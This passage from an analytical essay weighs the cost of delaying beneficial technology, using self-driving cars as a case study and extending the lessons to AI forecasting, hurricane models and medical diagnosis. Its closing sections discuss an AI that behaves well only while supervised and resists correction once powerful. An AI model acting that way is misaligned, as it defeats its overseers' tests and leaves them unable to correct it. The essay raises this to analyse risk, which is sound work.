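The 97% limit depends heavily on the assumed 1,400 years of life. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. The limit is also based on average years of life. At a 97% risk, a 3% chance of living 1,400 years averages 42 years per person, but everyone would almost certainly die at once. Many people would refuse that bet, and Bostrom's later models allow for risk aversion.

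Those models also let people wait while researchers make the AI safer. A year's wait gives everyone one more ordinary year, but some people die during it and miss the chance of a much longer life. Leaving out discounting and differences in quality of life, the wait is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than:

share of people who die that year × chance that the launch succeeds − 1/1,400

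Bostrom assumes that one person in 40 dies each year. If the risk of catastrophe is 20%, a one-year delay must lower it by about 1.9 percentage points to be worthwhile (0.025 × 0.8 − 0.0007). But at that death rate, about 200 million people would die each year, more than three times as many as his own daily figure implies. With 62 million deaths among roughly 8.2 billion people, a reduction of about 0.5 points would be enough. The difference matters most for short pauses, because more of today's population would die in each later year as it aged. Short pauses are also the ones that usually come out best in his models.

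In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan is to develop the AI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely, because researchers can learn most about its safety once they have the real system. He warns that a pause could come too early, push the work to less careful developers or become permanent. He writes that his analysis does not by itself imply any particular policy.

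The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, nevertheless reads the 2026 paper as a case for AI accelerationism, a position he calls "abhorrent". The argument depends heavily on whose lives are counted. The 2026 paper counts only people already alive. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical waste*, also counted the vast number of people who might live in the future, and concluded that a utilitarian should prioritize the safety of technological development over its speed.

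### Did GiveWell value faster self-driving cars?

Christiano (2013), in *Self-driving cars as a target for philanthropy*, argued that carmakers had too little incentive to speed up the adoption of self-driving cars, and that donors could help by funding research, testing, lobbying and advertising.

GiveWell (2014), which recommends charities to donors, briefly looked into speeding up the development of self-driving cars. It quoted Fagnant and Kockelman's estimate that roughly 10,000 lives and $100 billion would be saved a year if half of all cars were self-driving, but said it had not vetted those numbers. It did not estimate the value of getting the cars a year sooner, and it listed as an open question how much extra funding would speed up their development. It decided that other causes looked more promising because companies already had good reasons to pay for the research.

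That was a sensible decision. The 10,000 lives saved each year are the benefit of having the cars, but a donor needs to know how much sooner a donation would make the cars available. The industry went on to spend about $100 billion by 2021, so a $10 million grant would have added about 0.01%. A grant for something that companies neglected might have done more, but nobody had shown that it would.

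In *Long-term reasons to favour self-driving cars*, Cotton-Barratt and Farquhar gave a different reason to introduce the cars quickly. They thought society would learn from them how to deal with liability, sabotage and lost jobs before more dramatic kinds of automation arrived. This benefit doesn't require millions of cars, because Waymo's few thousand have already led California to rewrite its rules on reporting, permits and traffic violations.

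### Six premises and the record

To conclude that caution costs a large number of lives, someone has to accept six premises. Self-driving cars test each of them.

| Premise | Record for self-driving cars | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The harm is large | 36,640 Americans died on the roads in 2025 | Correct |
| The technology would prevent a stated share of it | Waymo has 82% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers | Better than sceptics expected, but not yet shown for deaths |
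| Without the delay, it would arrive by a stated date and at a stated scale | A public driverless service opened in 2020, but Waymo's cars drive about 0.008% of miles | Failed, mainly on scale |
| Caution is what delays it | Regulation explains little of the delay before 2020 and keeps a working service out of New York now | Mostly untested until the cars worked |
| Waiting makes it too little safer to be worth the cost | Waymo's patience paid off, and Cruise's haste cost it years | Depends on the company and the kind of waiting |
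| Nothing else would prevent the harm in the meantime | Other countries cut road deaths substantially without robotaxis | Wrong |

Critics still dispute the evidence on safety. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) reports a calculation by Matthew Raifman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, though they were not directly responsible for either. American drivers average about one death per 80 million miles, so Waymo's death rate is higher. But human drivers at that rate would have had 1.6 deaths over Waymo's distance, so two is consistent with a fleet that is no safer than human drivers or with a much safer one that had bad luck. If both crashes belong in the comparison, the most favourable estimate of lives saved so far falls from about five to about four.

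Koopman estimates that a clear comparison of deaths requires around 2 billion miles of driving. Waymo would take nearly seven more years to reach that total at its present pace, or much less if it reaches its target of 20,000 cars.

Zipper also warns that comfortable robotaxis could lead people to travel more. If self-driving cars drove every mile and were 20% safer than human drivers, a 30% increase in driving would raise crashes by 4% (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04). This objection is serious for cars that are only slightly safer than human drivers, but minor for a fleet with Waymo's record, because injury crashes would still fall by 77% even with 30% more driving.

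Officials were often more careful than companies about dates and scale. In November 2016, for example, Nextgov ran the headline *Mass Use of Driverless Cars Still 'Years Off,' Official Says* (2016). Two years earlier, Fagnant had pointed out to GiveWell that cars last 17 or 18 years, so even a perfect new model would take a long time to replace the old ones (GiveWell's *A conversation with Daniel Fagnant on March 18, 2014* (2014)). Robotaxis avoid part of that problem because one can do the work of several family cars.

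Fagnant also told GiveWell that the cars faced no significant ideological or structural opposition. Unions, taxi groups and local politicians began to matter much more once companies had cars to deploy. Before then, people could blame regulators for delays, but no one could test the claim because companies had no cars ready for the rules to hold back.

Experience with waiting supports both sides. Waymo moved slowly near Phoenix and now has the largest American fleet. Cruise expanded quickly in San Francisco, and its 2023 crash and poor disclosure set it back by at least a year before GM closed the robotaxi business. Fagnant had already said in 2014 that some people feared early fatal crashes would set the technology back.

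Waymo became safe by running a small driverless service on the road, studying the problems and expanding. Bostrom's model with safety tests leads to a similar policy for AI. Developers would launch soon if the tests went well and keep working if they went badly, rather than fix a launch date in advance. This policy could save lives through caution without making everyone wait for a perfect product.

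Road deaths can be prevented without self-driving cars, as Rosekind's own speech showed. He ended it with NHTSA's estimate that car safety technologies had saved 613,501 lives over 50 years, an average of more than 12,000 a year. Zipper lists other measures that cities and states could adopt now, such as speed cameras, roundabouts and devices that stop drivers from exceeding the speed limit. Helsinki and Oslo have each gone a year without a pedestrian or cyclist death, and neither has robotaxis.

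Optimism about a future technology can also delay these measures. Zipper fears that politicians will use robotaxis as an excuse to put off unpopular changes to streets. In 2014 Bryant Walker Smith, a law lecturer, told GiveWell that premature arguments about self-driving cars could block worthwhile transport projects, such as high-speed rail in California. If a city cancels a safer junction because it expects driverless cars in five years and they take 20, the forecast may lead to deaths.

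### Discounting a headline figure

The premises can be written as a calculation. For a delay of one year, the direct cost is:

cost of delay = yearly deaths × share prevented × chance of arriving on time × adoption share × share of the delay due to caution × share that nothing else would prevent − deaths that waiting prevents

Suppose someone in 2016 objected to a cautious rule because it might delay the cars promised for 2021 by a year. They could multiply Rosekind's 35,200 deaths by 94% and claim that the delay would lead to about 33,000 deaths. The table replaces the assumptions hidden in that figure with rough guesses that a careful person could have made at the time.

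| Step | Factor | Lives lost to a year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly road deaths | – | 35,200 |
| Share of deaths prevented when the cars replace human drivers | 80% | 28,160 |
| Chance that the cars would be ready by 2021 | 50% | 14,080 |
| Share of miles they would drive in their first year | 1% | 141 |
| Share of the delay that the rule would cause | 25% | 35 |
| Share of those deaths that nothing else would prevent | 90% | 32 |

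The figure falls by a factor of about 1,000, even though the technology works almost as well as its supporters say. Adoption makes by far the biggest difference. Doubling the chance of arrival, the adoption share and the rule's share of the blame would give about 250 lives, still less than 1% of the headline figure. The 1% adoption share was generous, since Waymo's share in late 2026 is less than a hundredth of that. Any deaths that the rule prevented by keeping out a company like Cruise would reduce the total further.

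The same calculation can also support complaints about delay. A company with Waymo's safety record might have 1,000 finished cars, a depot and enough staff to open in a new city where the law forbids driverless taxis. The cars would sit unused until the law changed. If they were allowed to operate and each drove 60,000 miles a year, they would drive 60 million miles a year in total. With passengers aboard for 52% of those miles, they would replace about 31 million miles of human driving.

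At the average rates in Waymo's comparison, human drivers would have between six and seven serious-injury crashes over those 31 million miles. The robotaxis would have fewer than one over all 60 million. The ban would therefore lead to about six more serious-injury crashes a year, and nearly 80 more injury crashes of any severity.

These numbers need almost no further reduction, because the cars exist, the size of the fleet is known, and only the law keeps them off the road. The main doubt is whether the company would leave them idle. If it sent them to another city, most of the benefit would move there. The doctors' complaint about state bans is strongest in cases like this one. Each thousand cars left idle would mean a handful of additional serious crashes a year, and probably less than one additional death.

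### Late benefits are still lost

Supporters of speed have a strong reply to the first example. Even if a forecast is wrong about when a technology will arrive, a needless year of delay can still make people lose a full year of its benefits. If self-driving cars would otherwise reach most of the country in 2070 instead of 2040, a rule that delays them by another year leaves people without them in 2070.

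The discounts for a late start and a small first-year fleet therefore don't apply to the long-run total, but the other discounts do. With a 50% chance of full adoption and 10% of the delay lasting until then, a one-year delay would eventually lead to about 1,300 additional deaths. If the rule causes only a quarter of that delay, it accounts for about 330 of them. That is ten times the direct loss in the first example, and about a hundredth of the 33,000 in the headline.

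A later arrival can still shrink the loss from delay if other safety measures keep improving in the meantime. If those measures cut road deaths by 2% a year, self-driving cars would have about 45% fewer deaths left to prevent after 30 years. For Bostrom, who counts only people alive today, a later arrival makes speed more urgent, because someone who dies before the cure arrives gets nothing from it.

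The reply applies to reckless companies as well as to regulators. If a year's delay caused by a cautious rule eventually leads to hundreds of deaths, so does a year's delay caused by a careless launch that turns the public or the authorities against the technology. In his manifesto, Andreessen blames only those who slow AI down on purpose. By the same reasoning, he should also blame developers whose haste leads to a long ban.

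## How far does the lesson of self-driving cars carry over to AI in general?

The lesson carries over best to AI that acts in the physical world or makes decisions where a mistake can hurt someone. It is a poor guide to how fast AI's abilities improve, because they have improved faster than most recent forecasts predicted. It is also little help with irreversible failures, since car companies could count their crashes, learn from them and fix the causes.

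### Forecasts that were too slow

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts, including some of Todd's own. Superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting world events) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it.

| Subject | Forecast | Record |
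|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
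| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | Hundreds of important open problems solved by October 2026 |

Anyone who had learned from self-driving cars to expect everything later than promised would have done even worse than these forecasters in every row of the table. Expecting delays helped only with predictions by the heads of AI companies, and then only as a small correction. Todd estimates that what they said would happen in six months took between six and 18 months.

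The forecasting records for self-driving cars and AI are more alike than they look. Many forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on tests, which measure what it can do, and many also underestimated what self-driving cars could do. Brooks was eight years too pessimistic about San Francisco, and Fagnant and Kockelman expected the first cars to be less safe than Waymo's are. The worst errors about cars concerned how widely people would use them. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Revenue is the main exception, because it depends on adoption and AI companies' sales still beat the forecasts, though sales don't measure how much good the products do.

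AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) assesses "the loudest public predictions about AI". By September, only one of the five settled forecasts, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, had come true. The misses included forecasts that radiologists would be obsolete and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Five forecasts picked for their loudness are a small and biased sample, but they fit the pattern from cars, in which people who promised to transform a whole occupation or industry by a certain year were usually too early.

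One reason Todd gives for the slow forecasts also applies to cars. On a steady exponential trend, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, but people tend to see a gain of only two percentage points. Waymo's share of American miles, now 0.008%, would still look negligible after three more doublings, at about 0.06%.

### Cars as evidence about when powerful AI will arrive

In *AGI Has Been Delayed* (2019), Brooks used self-driving cars to argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level abilities, was a long way off. He reasoned that such an AI would be able to drive, so it couldn't arrive before cars that drive anywhere a person can. Urmson, who had left Google to run Aurora, had said that driverless cars would join the roads over the next 30 to 50 years. Brooks concluded that AGI would take at least that long.

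The logic works if AGI has to do everything a person can. But Urmson may have been describing how long the cars would take to spread. One reader replied with an interview in which Urmson expected small services within five years, and Waymo opened one the next year. Brooks correctly answered that these would not be Level 5. The bigger problem is that AI doesn't acquire skills in the order people find natural. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics without first learning to drive anywhere a person can, so it could transform science, or do great harm, without passing Brooks's test.

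Christiano urged donors to support self-driving cars in 2013 and later lost money betting on them. *Self-driving car bets* (Christiano, 2023) describes his 2016 bet, at even odds, that driverless ride-hailing would reach ten American cities by July 2023. He made about a dozen such bets. When they failed, he gave a new median estimate of two and a half more years. That was nearly right, since Waymo passed ten cities in the first half of 2026.

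Christiano concluded that the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" is much larger than test scores suggest, but not that unreliability would delay every use of AI. Driving depends unusually heavily on avoiding mistakes in rare situations, whereas programmers can test their code before anyone relies on it. He still saw about a 30% chance that AI able to cheaply simulate any human expert would arrive by July 2033.

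He also disputes the idea that insiders were wildly optimistic about self-driving cars. The three people he asked who worked on them thought his odds were crazy, while the AI researchers he most respected thought 30% by 2033 was too low. If insiders' private opinions are the best guide, the two cases differ, because insiders were less optimistic than he was about cars and more optimistic about AI. But he asked only three people about cars, and the executives who promised self-driving cars by 2021 were insiders too.

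Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, sees a closer similarity between the two. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he recalled a perfect ride in a Google car in about 2014, after which he thought the technology was very close to ready. He described what followed as a "march of nines", in which going from 99% reliability to 99.9% takes as much work as going from 90% to 99%. He argued that important software also needs several nines, because one mistake can expose the personal data of millions of people.

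By that standard, AI's results on long tasks are less impressive than they sound. A system that completes three-hour tasks 80% of the time fails at one in five. In the earlier example, a car that handled 99% of situations correctly would still fail every ten miles. The comparison doesn't hold for tasks where a failure does little harm. Unlike a passenger in a car that fails, a programmer can throw away the fifth attempt and keep the other four.

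Patel raised two other differences. Developers of self-driving cars spent years teaching software to recognise what it saw and respond sensibly to something new, and today's general models can already do some of this. Running another copy of a model also costs far less than building another car. Karpathy doubted how much of the necessary ability general models already have, but conceded that "bits are a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world".

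That concession changes the estimate of deaths from delay. In the earlier calculation about a cautious rule in 2016, the cars drove 1% of miles in their first year, and the delay led to about 32 deaths. If the product had been software that reached 30% of its possible users in its first year, the same calculation would give about 950. Slow adoption did the most to lower the estimate for cars, and it mostly doesn't apply to AI that spreads like an app.

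Karpathy expects some of the other obstacles to remain, such as insurance, law and public hostility. Protesters can stop a Waymo by putting a traffic cone on it, and he asked what the equivalent would be for AI in general.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the slow progress of self-driving cars to how they learn. Better software lets a car drive in harder conditions, which produces better data, which improves the software. The game-playing program AlphaZero completed a similar loop in hours by playing against itself. Cars took more than two decades because safety limited how much each round could expand on the last. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will spread slowly wherever mistakes could have serious consequences. A reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that safety-critical uses spread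 slowly but argues that Narayanan and Kapoor use such points to understate AI's impact.

### A better hurricane forecast and a better diagnosis

Hurricane forecasting is at least a partial counterexample to that prediction. Lives depend on it, yet official forecasters adopted AI quickly. AI weather models have existed in some form since around 2022, according to WPLG Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). The US National Hurricane Center began using them in its operations in late June 2025. It had first tested them with its partners, according to the National Weather Service (2026).

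Three-day forecasts from the best-known model, Google DeepMind's, are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, according to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). WPLG Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that through 6 September 2026 it predicted storms' paths better than every other public model and the National Hurricane Center's official forecast. In October, conventional models at first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's predicted the western Florida Panhandle, where the storm came ashore. DeepMind's model predicted the storm's strength less accurately than the center's blended forecast did (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*).

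AI could spread quickly here because it did not have to work alone. Only one agency had to adopt it, and that agency's specialists were already comparing several models and deciding which to trust. Some models' predictions change wildly from one update to the next, and the specialists smooth out those jumps before the public sees them. This is closer to Level 2 driving automation than to Level 4. Fleets of Level 2 cars also grew quickly, because a human driver supervised the system.

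An extra day's warning saves lives only if forecasters turn the predicted path into a warning about wind and flooding, officials decide whom to evacuate, and people have a way to leave and somewhere to go. A fourth day of warning may change little for a county that can evacuate in two, but it could matter a great deal to a hospital that needs four. The published results measure errors in nautical miles, and nobody has yet used them to estimate any effect on lives saved.

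Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, is further from saving lives, although Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) has the grander title. The study appeared in *Science* on 22 October 2026. The system imitates a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, order tests and argue about the results, while keeping track of what each test costs. The Korean news item *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) gives the main results:

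| Simulated cases | MAI-DxO | Doctors with reference materials | Doctors without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% | 22% |

On a separate set of emergency cases, Microsoft's diagnostic system scored 80% and doctors 47%. The differences are large, but the doctors were generalists, and hospitals normally send such difficult cases to specialists or teams. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) also notes that the simulation did not show what would happen to patients. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

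A hypothetical hospital treats 1,000 patients, and its doctors miss a serious illness in 50 of them. If an AI catches half of those cases, doctors act on its advice four times in five, and earlier treatment saves one patient in ten, the AI saves two lives (50 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1). That would be an excellent result, but nobody could work it out from the 83% without knowing these rates. Any deaths from unnecessary treatment would also have to be subtracted from the two lives saved.

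Some medical AI has already failed at this stage. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the company Epic that predicted sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it partly relied on doctors having already spotted the illness.

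Of the two, the diagnostic system looks more like the self-driving car of about 2014, which gave excellent rides under chosen conditions but had no record of driving without a human in charge. It could still spread much faster than the car, since a hospital can install software without buying a fleet. If doctors use it as a second opinion, it may follow the path of the hurricane models instead. A developer who wanted it to treat patients with no doctor involved would face the full problem that developers of self-driving cars faced.

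### What plays the part of miles and crashes?

People could settle many arguments about Waymo because they could count its miles and crashes and compare both with human drivers' records. Few uses of AI have a count of how much the system was used, a count of how often it failed, and a human record to compare them with.

| Use of AI | Amount of use | Failures | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis | Miles | Crashes, mostly known within days | Human drivers in the same places |
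| Hurricane forecasts | Forecasts issued | Distance between the forecast and the storm | The official forecast |
| Diagnosis | Patients | Missed illnesses, which may surface late or never | Doctors seeing similar patients |
| Writing software | Changes to the code | Faults and security holes, some hidden for years | Programmers on similar work, seldom recorded |
| Choosing what people see on social media | Hours of use | Disputed | No obvious one |
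| AI that escapes human control | Unclear | No past catastrophe to count | None |

Weather forecasting has the best evidence in the table, better even than driving. Within days, forecasters can check a forecast against what the storm did, and the National Hurricane Center publishes the scores, most recently for the 2025 season in Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues' *Forecast Verification Report* (2026). Models can also be compared on the same storm, while a Waymo and a human driver never meet exactly the same traffic. For Hurricane Melissa in 2025, NOAA, the center's parent agency, found that DeepMind's model matched or slightly beat the official forecast, which beat nearly every other model.

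Doctors and hospitals could produce similar evidence for AI diagnosis by randomly assigning patients to care with or without the AI and following them for months. That evidence would be stronger than Waymo's, but it would take longer to collect, and a new version of the software might replace the tested one before the results arrived.

Measuring harm also affects how companies behave. Narayanan and Kapoor think safer self-driving companies did better in the market because people could easily trace a crash to the company responsible. Researchers still dispute how much harm social media feeds do, so a careless platform may lose nothing. But measuring harm does not always lead to regulation. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, a former adviser to NHTSA recalls asking the US Senate in 2016 to regulate AI in vehicles, weeks before a Tesla driver died while using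 the company's driver assistance. Neither the request nor the death led the government to act.

### When a failure can't be undone

A car crash harms the people nearby, and the police usually record it. The company can then update every car, or a regulator can take the whole fleet off the road, as California did with Cruise. Either step ends the danger to everyone else, though the victims may never recover. RAND's case for launching early, in which later improvements outweigh the first crashes, depended on being able to detect and correct failures this way.

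Even self-driving cars can fail together, as Waymo's did during the San Francisco power cut. The cars treated dark traffic lights as four-way stops and sometimes sent remote staff requests to confirm before going on. The requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, according to Noema's *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, so cars stood still at junctions across the area. A human driver's confusion doesn't spread to thousands of others at the same moment. The disruption was temporary, though, and the cars left the junctions after the power came back.

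Many AI failures would be reversible in the same way. Automated trading probably contributed to the "flash crash" in American share prices in 2010, and regulators responded with circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too far. But some researchers fear an AI that gains enough power to resist correction, or that helps someone start a pandemic. Such a failure could affect everyone and leave no chance to build a better version. The usual case for launching early and learning from mistakes is that later versions will save enough lives to offset the early losses, so launching this kind of AI early needs a separate defence.

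Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations give AI important work only after it has done well at less important work. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they let it run anything important. Waymo followed roughly this path, first using safety drivers, then carrying selected riders, and then opening to the public.

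The usual objection to applying the lesson to AI in general is that a sufficiently capable AI might behave well because it is supervised, and stop once it has enough power. Nobody has this worry about a Waymo that drives carefully in Phoenix before the company sends it to Los Angeles. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have shown some deceptive behaviour, but they regard it as an engineering problem. Developers can inspect a model's internal workings, which is hard to do with a dishonest employee, and can use other AI systems to look for deception.

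RAND's test of 275 million miles without a death works only if the next miles are like the previous ones. If an AI would act differently once it had more power, good behaviour on a million closely supervised tasks would be almost no evidence of how it would behave afterwards, because it did not have that power during any of them. Staged release can still reveal ordinary errors, weak safeguards and careless developers. To rely on it against deception, developers would also need evidence that their tests can catch a model that behaves well only to pass them, and the safety record of self-driving taxis cannot provide that evidence.
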